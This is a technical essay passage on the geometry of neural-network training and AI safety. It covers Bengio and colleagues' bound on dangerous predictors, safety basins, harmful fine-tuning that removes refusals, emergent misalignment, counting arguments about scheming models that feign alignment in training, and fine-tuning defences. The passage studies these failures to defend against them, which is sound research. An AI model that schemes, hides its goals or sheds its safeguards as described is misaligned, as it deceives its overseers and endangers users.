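$$R_{\text{shell}} = \max_B\, \mu(A\mid B), \qquad \nu_t(A\mid B) \le C_{\text{bad}}\;\mu(A\mid B) \ \text{ for every } t \text{ and } B .$$

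The result then takes one line:

$$\nu_t(A) = \sum_B \nu_t(B)\,\nu_t(A\mid B) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}} .$$

Only this line is proved; the limit $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an assumption. Some finite constant always works if there are finitely many bands and training never reaches a set that has zero probability at initialisation, but it may be so large that the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Like Oberman's bounds, the theorem covers the chance that the model is dangerous at a given step, not the chance that it has ever been dangerous.

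The safety case therefore depends on informal arguments that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is not enormous. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were $10^{-20{,}000}$, the bound would be one in ten billion even if training enriched the dangerous set by a factor of $10^{19{,}990}$. The argument for $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training which never rewards consequences has no signal pointing towards the dangerous set, so any enrichment must come from accidental correlations between danger and what training does respond to, such as gradients and curvature.

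The argument for $R_{\text{shell}}$ is geometric. In the simplest case, the Predictors in a band all deviate from the posterior by the same amount, in uniformly random directions of a $d$-dimensional space. A Predictor is dangerous if at least a share $v$ of its squared deviation lies in $m$ particular directions. The average share is $m/d$, and larger shares quickly become very improbable. With $d=10^6$, $m=100$ and $v=1\%$, the dangerous fraction is below $e^{-18{,}000}$.

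This result depends heavily on the directions being equally likely. Suppose the loss has 100 times lower curvature in the 100 harmful directions than in the others. Predictors with the same loss then spread ten times as far along the harmful directions, and about 45% of the band is dangerous. A factor of 100 is not extreme, since the curvatures of the small recurrent networks mentioned earlier spanned nine orders of magnitude, although those were curvatures in weight space and the geometric argument concerns the space of answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful deviations lie along flat directions. They propose requiring that questions about harm make up at least a minimum share of training, so that errors on them raise the loss.

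The assumption that errors are independent is a bigger weakness. If one Predictor in a million underestimates risk everywhere for a single reason, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least about one in a million, however many errors the harm requires. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues call the 1% in their example illustrative, but a number like $10^{-20{,}000}$ can't be derived without independence.

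### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues discuss several objections, including that a capable Predictor might learn to steer the world so that its predictions come true. They reply that training does not reward steering, because each run uses a fixed dataset and gets no feedback from the effects of deployment.

Another objection is that training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, or that the network might develop an internal optimiser with its own goals. The reply is that the Predictor equals the posterior at the exact minimum of the loss, and that before training reaches that minimum, sustaining a harm requires a structured pattern of errors, whatever mechanism produces them. This reply assumes that structured patterns are rare, so it does not support that claim. An internal optimiser could also be a single cause that produces all the errors together.

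Bengio and colleagues concede more about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that a model's answers need not reflect what its network has computed. The Predictor has to explain its answers through explicit statements and give those statements consistent probabilities, which makes some kinds of concealment harder. But they accept that beliefs the network can't express in words might remain hidden.

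The argument also leaves out misuse and harms from uncoordinated honest mistakes. It depends on the posterior itself being safe behind the guardrail, which is a separate assumption because many releases that each add an acceptable risk could together create an unacceptable one.

Researchers could test the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by searching a narrow loss band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim, though a search that found none would do little to confirm it. Bengio and colleagues suggest stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics as a possible way to explore the bands.

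Their Predictor would start from random weights, not from a pre-trained language model. The experiments below mostly use ordinary language models, so they test the geometric intuitions behind the argument rather than the theorem itself.

### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a safety basin in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They tested four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna). They moved each model in small steps along a random direction in weight space, scaled to the size of each layer's weights. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and identified refusals by their typical phrases.

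Close to the original weights, the models went on refusing. Past a certain distance the refusals vanished almost at once, like a step. General ability behaved differently and declined gradually from the start. The models still wrote fluently where they had stopped refusing, so the edge is not simply the point at which a model breaks down into nonsense. (A safety basin is a region of similar behaviour. It need not coincide with a basin of the training loss.)

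The four models looked about equally safe at their original weights, where each complied with at most 2.5% of 520 harmful requests. Averaging safety over a neighbourhood of the weights showed a larger difference that tests of a single checkpoint would miss, with Llama 3 ranking first and Vicuna last.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and repeated the safety test. They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions in weight space leave the safety score unchanged.

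Knowing that at least 90% of random directions are safe would be reassuring about a common failure, but it is very weak evidence about a rare one. Testing 44 random directions without finding a failure is enough to support that figure at 99% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one direction in a million is unsafe would take about 4.6 million directions without a failure.

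Chen and colleagues also found that the flat floor and sharp edge appear only when the test marks each answer as right or wrong. The probabilities a model assigns to answers change smoothly, so the model can drift towards the edge of its safety basin while its score stays perfect.

### Random directions and gradient directions

The same models are fragile in other directions. Chen and colleagues used gradients to search for the most damaging direction, matched in length to the random noise. Every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they tried in that direction.

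Fine-tuning falls in between. Qwen2.5-7B behaved much as it did under random noise when its weights were moved towards those of its official long-context version. Moving towards a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, gave a narrower basin with steeper sides. Safety collapsed quickly in the direction given by just ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact. Peng and colleagues also describe harmful fine-tuning as dragging a model out of its safety basin.

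High-dimensional geometry explains the contrast. A random vector in $d$ dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, with only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length along that direction. With 7 billion weights, noise of 0.01 per weight has a total length of about 840 but moves the model only about 0.01 along any particular direction. An update of length 1 that points straight at the edge is about 1/840 as long as the noise, but it moves the model about 100 times as far towards the edge.

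The drift in SGD points in a direction that lowers the loss, and in the image classifiers that Chaudhari and Soatto measured, the noise acted in at most 2% of the directions in weight space. A wide safety basin under random noise is therefore decent evidence about how Langevin dynamics behaves over a short time, because its noise is equal in all directions, but it is poor evidence about SGD, especially if the loss rewards something unsafe.

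It is possible to get a guarantee for every direction, but the guarantee is tiny. Let $p$ be the average safety score of a model whose weights receive Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Chen and colleagues apply a theorem from randomised smoothing, which shows that after any update of length $r$, the average score is still at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For Qwen2.5-7B they establish $p\ge0.9$ at $\sigma=0.003$. The guaranteed score then drops to 50% at $r\approx0.0038$, while the noise itself has a length of about 250. So the radius that is safe in every direction is about 65,000 times smaller than the distance that is safe in most directions. The guarantee also applies only to a model that adds fresh noise to its weights, not to the original one.

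If the harmful directions were few and distinct, developers could monitor or block them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such directions exist in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and extracted the main directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics problems or on harmful examples, and kept only the part of the update that lay along those directions.

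Useful and harmful updates had the same share of their squared length in the alignment directions. Keeping only the part of an update in these directions improved mathematical ability more than keeping an equally large random part, but it also increased harmfulness more. These seem to be directions in which the model is sensitive to any training. When Ponkshe and colleagues mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the alignment directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical ability both fell.

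This is good evidence against a simple linear filter, but the safe region could still be curved or otherwise more complicated. It also bears on $C_{\text{bad}}$. If ordinary and harmful learning use the same directions, ordinary training would tend to move the weights along directions that matter for safety. The accidental correlations that Bengio and colleagues hope are small could then be substantial.

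### Narrow and general misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow subject can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) investigates why the broad change happens when a narrow one would also fit the data.

The researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not help much, since the model still gave misaligned answers to general questions when only a sixth of the data was bad. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise it directly for changing its answers on other subjects. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up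 to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

They compared the two solutions in three ways:

- The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data, with a smaller change to the weights.
- When they added noise to the learned weights, the loss of the narrow solution rose faster.
- When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned back into the general one.

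Under the Gibbs density, the general solution has more probability because its basin is both deeper and wider. The third result also suggests that the narrow solution isn't a stable minimum without the penalty, so training can leave it without a rare noise fluctuation.

It is not obvious why a model that is bad at everything should fit medical data better. One hypothesis, from the discussion below the post, is that the narrow model must recognise whether a question is medical, and is slightly less confident in its answers because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. If it misclassifies 1% of examples and gives the target answer a probability of one in 10,000 on each, these failures add 0.09 to the average loss. The general model does not need to make this distinction. The researchers had not yet tested this hypothesis.

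The finding matters for $R_{\text{shell}}$ because the cause can be very small. In one version of the experiment, training only a single vector added to one of the model's 48 layers was enough to produce misaligned answers on many subjects. Multiplying the probabilities of these answers as if they were independent would give far too small a probability of seeing them together. The experiment is much weaker evidence about $C_{\text{bad}}$, because its training data rewarded harmful answers and an honest Predictor's data would not.

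Models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers to the general questions until the researchers scaled up the learned weights. Training had moved these models towards the failure region, but not far enough for an ordinary test to detect it.

Later work partly supports the account. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports results for 29 learning-rate schedules on one combination of model and subject. None improved broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss, as one would expect if the general solution is easier to learn.

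*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but at first a few aligned examples seemed to erase it almost immediately. After the researchers normalised the data while preserving its meaning, the models repeatedly became misaligned and realigned. Their internal representations drifted back and forth whether the models were getting better or worse. The researchers suspect that part of the effect comes from the datasets and evaluations. If so, the general solution may be easy to reach but not a deep or lasting basin.

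### Counting arguments for scheming

A scheming model behaves well in training because it expects to gain power that way, and pursues other goals later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses a counting argument for expecting such models. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to perform well in training. There are therefore more kinds of schemer than non-schemer, and on the strict version of the argument, it follows that training will probably select a schemer.

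Bengio and colleagues count patterns of error, most of which are harmless. The strict argument has the same form but the opposite conclusion, because it is based on a count of goals, most of which lead to scheming.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody about a network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}000{,}000}$ functions fit the examples perfectly. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers on nearly all the remaining problems. The counting argument would therefore imply that the network fails on new problems, but in practice such networks learn to generalise.

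Networks can represent the bad functions, so SGD must avoid them for some other reason. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and co-authors deliberately trained classifiers that were almost perfect on the training data but near chance on new data. These networks lay close to the path of ordinary SGD, which still ended at a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

Belrose and Pope criticise the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one. Its results depend on how the possibilities are divided up, so counting goals, functions and weight settings gives three different answers. They also deny that networks have a separate component that holds a goal and could hold any other goal equally well, so they see no reason to count goals in particular.

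The parody convincingly refutes the strict counting argument, but Carlsmith relies on that argument only partly. He warns that counting can fail to account for the full selection power of training, and he leans towards a "hazy" version. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a specific reason to think training avoids them. Belrose and Pope answer that a hazy argument for overfitting would have looked just as plausible but been wrong.

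The comparison with overfitting is less decisive. Overfitting causes errors on new data of the same kind as the training data, and decades of experiments have established that networks mostly avoid it. A schemer would perform well on such data, so these experiments are not evidence that training avoids schemers. Successful generalisation shows that training strongly favours some functions that fit the data over others, but not whether it favours an honest model over one that only pretends to be honest.

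Both sides need to know how much probability training gives to the region of schemers. If training favours regions in proportion to their volume in weight space, the number of goals a schemer could have matters only in combination with the volume that each one occupies. If honest networks fill a share of $10^{-1{,}000}$ of the space and each kind of schemer fills $10^{-1{,}050}$, it would take $10^{50}$ kinds of schemer to match the volume of the honest networks. It would take only ten if each kind filled $10^{-1{,}001}$.

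### Measuring volumes

The volume hypothesis holds that networks generalise well because simple, well-generalising functions occupy more of weight space. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) reviews some evidence for it. Chiang and co-authors drew random weights until some fit the training data, and on very simple tasks the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Mingard and co-authors (2021) reported evidence that the probability of SGD finding a function is close to that function's Bayesian posterior probability, where the prior is the distribution of functions that randomly initialised networks compute.

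Scherlis and Belrose don't believe that training samples exactly from such a posterior. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics would in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time, and SGD's distribution within each basin differs from the posterior. They find it more plausible that volume determines how training divides its probability between basins. This can't be true in general, because two basins with the same shape can have very different long-run probabilities if their noise differs.

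Their own contribution is a way to measure the volume around one trained network. They start from the network's weights and move in a straight line until the behaviour has changed by a set amount. The measure of change is the average KL divergence between the old and new output distributions. The neighbourhood consists of everything reachable in this way, and its volume is the probability that a random initialisation would land in it. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, and a threshold of 0.01 nats, they estimate

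$$10^{-360{,}000{,}000} ,$$

which is nearly 12 decimal digits for each parameter.

Such a number is hard to estimate. If $r(u)$ is the distance to the edge in direction $u$, the ordinary volume in $n$ dimensions is proportional to the average of $r(u)^n$. With 31 million dimensions, a direction in which the edge is 1% further away contributes about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much to this average. The average therefore depends almost entirely on rare directions that a random sample misses. Scherlis and Belrose say that averaging over random directions usually gives an estimate millions of orders of magnitude too small.

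Importance sampling improves the volume estimate by favouring directions that appear flat from information the Adam optimiser already stores. The estimate is still right on average, so it exceeds the true volume by a factor of $k$ with probability at most $1/k$. The larger of two such estimates is therefore almost always the better one.

Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume of a language model's neighbourhood in weight space shrinks during training, and that networks which generalise badly have smaller neighbourhoods than those which generalise well. This fits the volume hypothesis and explains how SGD could pass so many bad networks without stopping at one. But they did not compare safe and unsafe behaviour.

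*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes further problems with measurements of this kind. Straight lines miss the parts of a curved region that lie behind its edge. Random directions can line up with the flat axes of a small basin and make it look larger than its neighbours. Rescaling one layer and undoing the change in the next can alter the measured volume without changing the network's behaviour.

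For safety, the required precision is the main obstacle. An error of 0.01% in the exponent for Pythia 31M is 36,000 orders of magnitude, which is too large to detect the $10^{-20{,}000}$ in the chatbot example.

The local learning coefficient is a related measure. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with models whose minima have flat directions. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is within $c$ of its lowest value $f(\theta^\ast)$. As $c$ shrinks,

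$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda} ,$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. For a bowl with positive curvature in all $d$ directions it is $d/2$. Flat directions make it smaller.

Langevin sampling can estimate $\lambda$. Under a Gibbs density with a low temperature $T$, confined to the surroundings of the minimum, the average excess loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[f]-f(\theta^\ast) = \frac{\int_0^\infty c\;e^{-c/T}\,c^{\lambda-1}\,dc}{\int_0^\infty e^{-c/T}\,c^{\lambda-1}\,dc} = \lambda T .$$

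To estimate $\lambda$, one runs Langevin dynamics with an extra pull that keeps the run near the trained weights, then divides the average rise in the loss by the temperature. If $T=0.0001$ and the loss rises by 0.05 on average, then $\lambda$ is 500. For a bowl, the average rise is $dT/2$, which matches the earlier calculation for a settled run.

The coefficient $\lambda$ determines how the balance between two minima with the same loss changes with temperature. If one has $\lambda=500$ and the other $\lambda=510$, lowering the temperature tenfold makes the second another $10^{10}$ times less probable relative to the first. The balance at any given temperature also depends on constants that the exponent $\lambda$ doesn't include. Scherlis and Belrose add that the Langevin runs take many passes through the data to settle, whereas their estimate needs only a few samples. A run that hasn't settled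 in the flat directions gives the wrong $\lambda$ for the same reason that it gives the wrong stationary distribution.

### Unsafe models with the same loss

Volume matters most when safe and unsafe models have the same loss, because only a difference in volume can then make one group more probable than the other under the Gibbs density. But the two groups may have equal volume. Suppose a network has an input that is always zero in training, and a weight $w$ multiplies it. When that input is nonzero in use, the network behaves badly if $w$ is positive and well if $w$ is negative.

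The loss doesn't depend on $w$, so SGD leaves $w$ at its starting value, as it does with the unused directions in linear regression. Weight decay shrinks $w$ without changing its sign. Langevin noise moves $w$ back and forth across zero, which makes each sign equally likely. If $w$ starts positive half the time, half of all runs end up unsafe, regardless of the step size, the length of training or the number of other parameters. The theorem of Bengio and colleagues still holds here, with $R_{\text{shell}}=1/2$ and $C_{\text{bad}}=1$.

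The example generalises. If safe and unsafe networks can be exchanged in a way that preserves the loss, the noise and the initialisation, then training must give both groups the same probability. Any proof that the unsafe group is rare, if it uses only these properties, also proves that its safe counterpart is rare.

Real networks are rarely so symmetric, and the unsafe version may need more information in its weights. If a hidden rule takes 100 more bits than honest behaviour does, then under the volume hypothesis it is about $2^{-100}$, or $10^{-30}$, times as likely. This factor depends on the length of the rule, not on how many harmful answers it produces, so a rule that causes 10,000 coordinated errors may need no more bits than one that causes ten. It may even need fewer bits than the safer alternative, as when a model that gives bad advice on everything is easier to learn than one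 that gives it only on medicine.

Bengio and colleagues try to rule out unsafe models with the same loss as safe ones by training the Predictor on questions about harm. In their idealised setting, the training distribution covers every question whose answer could change the probability of the harm, so a wrong answer to any of them raises the loss. A real run can only sample these questions. If there are $10^{12}$ of them, and a run trains on a billion questions of which 1% come from this set, it covers at most one in 100,000 of them. Two Predictors can give different answers to all the others and still have the same measured loss.

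## Ways to make visits rarer

Developers can change how often training visits a failure region by changing the step size, the loss, the data or which models they keep. Some of these changes reduce the long-run share of unsafe models but leave a first visit just as likely, while others mainly keep a run in whatever region it already occupies.

### Step size and batch size

If unsafe models have a higher loss than safe ones, lowering the effective temperature $\eta s^2/2$ makes them rarer. Under the Gibbs density, a model whose loss is higher by $\Delta$ is $r = e^{-2\Delta/(\eta s^2)}$ times as likely. Halving the temperature turns $r$ into $r^2$, so a ratio of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in a million. If the unsafe and safe models have the same loss, the ratio stays at 1 whatever the temperature. If the unsafe model has the lower loss, as in reward hacking, lowering the temperature makes it more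 likely, and halving it turns odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour into a million to 1.

With SGD, halving the step size or doubling the batch size halves the temperature and doubles the number of training examples needed to cover the same training time. A larger batch helps less with Adam, because its square-root scaling rule implies that the batch has to be four times as large to halve the temperature when noise dominates the gradient.

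A lower temperature also makes exits exponentially rarer, including exits from bad basins. Suppose a safe and an unsafe basin have the same shape, the unsafe minimum is 0.05 higher, the barrier is 0.5 above the safe minimum, and $s=1$. In the long run, the unsafe basin holds 27% of the probability at $\eta=0.1$ and only 0.005% at $\eta=0.01$. But if the developer cuts the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 all at once, practically no run then crosses the barrier, so the 27% of runs in the unsafe basin stay there.

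Fine-tuning experiments suggest that smaller steps help, though not necessarily by lowering the temperature. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that when Llama models are fine-tuned on harmless data, better choices of step size, batch size and number of steps cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%, with no loss of usefulness. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harmfulness rose to a plateau once the step size exceeded $5\times10^{-5}$. But in a short run, a larger step size also moves the model further from its starting point, so these results don't separate the effects of noise and drift. Harmfulness in the second study peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20, whereas a pure temperature effect would make it fall steadily as the batch size grows.

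### Slow cooling and fast decay

Cooling slowly gives a run more time to leave bad basins before the noise becomes too weak. *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (Hajek, 1988) shows how slow the cooling must be for simulated annealing, a search method that usually moves downhill but sometimes accepts an uphill move, with a probability that depends on a temperature. Let $D$ be the depth of the deepest local minimum that isn't global, where depth is the smallest climb needed to reach a lower point. If the temperature at step $k$ is $c/\log(1+k)$, the search converges to the global minimum if and only if $c\ge D$.

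Under the cooling schedule $T_k = c/\log(1+k)$, the chance of escaping from the deepest trap, of depth $D$, at step $k$ is roughly $e^{-D/T_k} = (1+k)^{-D/c}$. If $c\ge D$, these chances add up to infinity and the run is certain to escape eventually. If $c<D$, the sum is finite and some runs never escape.

The same rule holds for Langevin dynamics, and it is far too slow for training. With a barrier of 0.5 and $s=1$, the step size can't fall faster than $1/\log t$, so reaching 0.01 takes $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, units of training time. Tang and Zhou (2021), in *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization*, bound how quickly the risk falls. If the temperature is $E/\log t$ with $E>D$, then

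$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(\theta_t)-f_{\min}>\delta\big)\le C\,t^{-r},\qquad r\approx\min\Big\{\frac{\delta}{E},\ \frac12\Big(1-\frac{D}{E}\Big)\Big\} .$$

The bound covers a failure region whose loss is more than $\delta$ above the minimum. With $D=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the best choice is $E=0.6$, which gives $r=1/12$. Making the bound ten times smaller then takes $10^{12}$ times as long. The upper bound on $C$ also grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

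People who use annealing have always cooled faster than the convergence theorems allow. An early convergence proof for restoring noisy images required $e^{40{,}000}$ pixel updates to reach a temperature of 0.5 on an image of about 20,000 pixels. The accompanying experiments reached that temperature in at most 1,000 passes over the image and produced good restorations.

There is also a theoretical case for cooling fast. Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, compare annealing with a method that runs $N$ copies of Langevin dynamics at a constant temperature, keeps the lowest-loss point that any of them visited, and finishes with noiseless gradient descent. Let $p$ be the acceptable chance of failure, $L=\log(1/p)$, $\varepsilon$ the required accuracy in the loss, and $E$ a number slightly above the largest barrier. Let $g$ be the margin by which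 the loss outside the best basin exceeds the minimum. The training times are then roughly

$$\text{annealing: } e^{LE/\varepsilon},\qquad\text{constant temperature, then descent: } N e^{LE/(gN)}+\frac1\mu\log\frac{C}{\varepsilon} ,$$

where $\mu$ and $C$ describe how fast gradient descent converges inside the basin. For $p=10^{-6}$, $E=0.5$, $g=0.25$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, annealing takes about $10^{300}$ units of time. The other method takes about $10^{12}$ with one copy and 2 million with two. The noise only has to get the run into the right basin, and descent supplies the accuracy cheaply.

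These low-temperature estimates leave out factors that can grow rapidly with dimension, and Kontoyiannis and Meyn found test problems where the estimates were quantitatively unreliable. The method also has a safety limitation: it searches for the lowest loss, so it avoids unsafe models only if a safe model fits best.

Language-model developers arrived at a similar schedule by experiment. In warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which *Through the River* (2025) describes as widely adopted, the step size rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) recounts that the loss falls slowly in the constant phase and sharply in the decay. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) notes that improvement speeds up as soon as the decay begins, whereas it slows towards the end of a cosine schedule, which lowers the step size gradually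 throughout.

The usual explanation, from Wen and co-authors, is that the loss surface resembles a river valley. Noise makes the run bounce between the steep walls as it slowly moves downstream. In each steep direction, the bouncing adds about $\eta s^2/4$ to the loss, which decaying the step size removes. Progress along the flat floor is proportional to the sum of the step sizes, so the run gets further with a large constant step size. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) adds that in a very flat, slowly turning valley, momentum helps mainly by permitting larger steps.

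This picture suggests that decaying the step size brings a run down from a failure region on the valley walls, but not back from one further downstream, which the large constant step size would have reached sooner. Lowering the step size linearly from 0.1 to zero over 10,000 steps takes 500 units of time. That is ample for a direction with curvature 1 to settle, but a direction with curvature 0.0001 loses only 5% of its displacement.

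The sharp drop in loss isn't evidence that the run has found a better basin. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) cites work by Schaipp et al. in which bounds from convex optimisation predict the shape of the loss curve, and a convex loss has no barriers to cross.

The plateau step size may also affect how close a run gets to its new equilibrium. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (Liu and Hu, 2025) analyses a simplified valley and finds that, for some loss surfaces, one plateau step size makes the slowest-decaying mode vanish. The run then settles faster while the step size decays than it would from a lower plateau, much as hot water is said to freeze sooner than cold.

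*Through the River* notes that a model's final quality is hard to judge before the step size decays, because the model changes so much during the decay. Safety tests run before the decay should have the same problem. A developer can get a better preview by copying the model, training the copy with a quickly decaying step size and testing the result.

### Weight averaging

Averaging the weights over many steps narrows the spread without slowing the run. In a bowl with curvature $\lambda$, the average of the last $n$ steps has variance

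$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar\theta)\approx\frac{s^2}{\lambda^2 n}$$

if $n$ is much larger than $1/(\eta\lambda)$. The step size has dropped out. With $\eta=0.1$, $s=\lambda=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the standard deviation is 0.01, compared with 0.23 for a single model. Getting the same spread from smaller steps would require a step size of 0.0002 and make the run 500 times slower. The cost is a second copy of the weights, plus a lag of about half the averaging window.

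The run itself is unchanged, since training still computes each gradient at the current weights. It enters the failure region and leaves its basin as often as before. Averaging therefore helps when only the averaged model reaches users, but not when the intermediate models act as agents during training. (Schedule-free optimisers are different. They compute gradients near the average, so the path changes too.)

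The average can also be worse than any of the models that went into it. If a run spends half the window in each of two basins, the average may lie on the ridge between them. If the run follows a bend in a valley, the average lies inside the bend, off the valley floor. Averaging models from two safe basins could produce an unsafe model if the region between them is unsafe.

The averaging method in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* draws on the original model's weights, so it also anchors the fine-tuned model to the original. Suppose a running average starts at the aligned model and keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step. The aligned model still makes up 37% of the average after 1,000 steps, but less than 0.005% after 10,000. The averaging therefore protects a short fine-tuning run, but not one that continues indefinitely.

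### Penalties and anchors

A penalty can separate safe models from unsafe ones with the same loss, which lower temperatures and averaging don't do. Suppose a developer adds to the loss a term that is zero outside $A$ and rises to $c$ just inside its edge. Under the Gibbs density, this multiplies the odds of being in $A$ by about $e^{-2c/(\eta s^2)}$, which is roughly 1/22,000 when $c=0.05$ and $\eta s^2=0.01$.

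A penalty applied only inside $A$ does not prevent the first visit. The loss is unchanged until the run enters $A$, so the run takes the same steps and arrives at the same time. The penalty makes entry rarer only if it starts rising outside $A$. If it reaches $c$ at the edge of $A$, the entry rate falls by roughly the same exponential factor.

In a language model, a penalty usually acts on examples of bad behaviour. For example, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that raises the loss on harmful inputs while preserving performance on the task. Such a penalty creates an energy gap only for failures that the examples reveal.

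An anchor, which needs no such examples, adds $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}|\theta-\theta_0|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta_0$ is a trusted model. Like weight decay, it limits how far the run drifts along flat directions, but it keeps the run near $\theta_0$ instead of near zero. It also limits learning, because a direction with curvature $\lambda$ moves only $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$ of the way to its optimum. With $\kappa=0.01$, that is 99% for a curvature of 1 and 9% for a curvature of 0.001.

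An anchor that treats all directions alike restricts harmless changes unnecessarily if only some directions are dangerous. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured how far they could move the weights of three chat models in each of two directions before safety failed. The first was the alignment direction, which is the aligned model's weights minus those of its unaligned base model. The second came from fine-tuning on harmful examples.

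| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

AsFT penalises the part of each update that is orthogonal to the alignment direction. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles on 1,000 examples, of which between 0% and 20% were harmful. On average, the model answered 21.5% of unseen malicious requests unsafely after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.1% after AsFT, which also made it slightly more accurate at the task. Safe LoRA, which projects the update onto an alignment subspace after training, reached 6.8% but lost about two points of accuracy. On mathematics problems, AsFT reduced the share of unsafe answers from 56.0% to 14.4%, so a substantial risk remained.

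The results are good, but the explanation is less certain. Yang and colleagues emphasise that harmful updates are nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006, but so is almost any update in so many dimensions. If the penalty spares only the alignment direction, it covers more than 99.999% of the squared length of such an update and works much like an ordinary anchor. Their baselines don't include a plain distance penalty, which would be the natural comparison. Ponkshe and colleagues' results also suggest that direction alone doesn't distinguish harmful updates from useful ones.

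*Safety Anchor* (2026) argues that large models are so redundant that harmful fine-tuning can get around restrictions on their internal weights. It proposes constraining the last step of the model's processing instead.

### Choosing the training examples

A developer can leave out the examples that pull the model towards the edge of its safety basin, without changing the loss function. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use gradient size to identify these examples. For each batch, they drop examples with unusually high or low loss, then train on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size.

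In one study, researchers fine-tuned three chat models on four harmless datasets in sequence: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. At each stage they gave every model 520 harmful requests and counted how many produced an unsafe answer.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random selection | Median-gradient selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
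| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The random selection is an important control because training on fewer examples preserves some safety by itself. The improvement over random selection is large, though the rates varied a lot between stages, with a standard deviation of 17 points for LLaMA under the new method. Task performance stayed competitive, and computing the gradients added 51% overhead to training.

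Large gradients could do harm by strengthening the noise or by pulling the average step in a bad direction (drift). Clipping doesn't change a gradient's direction, and it lowered the rate for Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%, which suggests the harm comes from drift. In a sample of the general instructions, the high-gradient examples had answers averaging 11.5 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 54.6 for the middle group. These examples seem mostly to teach a model that normally writes at length to answer briefly, and its refusals weaken as a side effect.

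Bach and colleagues also tried penalising changes in the model's answer probabilities. This barely helped Qwen2.5 and LLaMA, and Qwen3 became slightly less safe. Elastic weight consolidation, which more strongly restricts changes to weights that matter more to earlier tasks, halved the rate for Qwen2.5 but left LLaMA at 40.2%. Selecting the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer than selecting those with median gradients, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

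### Checking and rolling back

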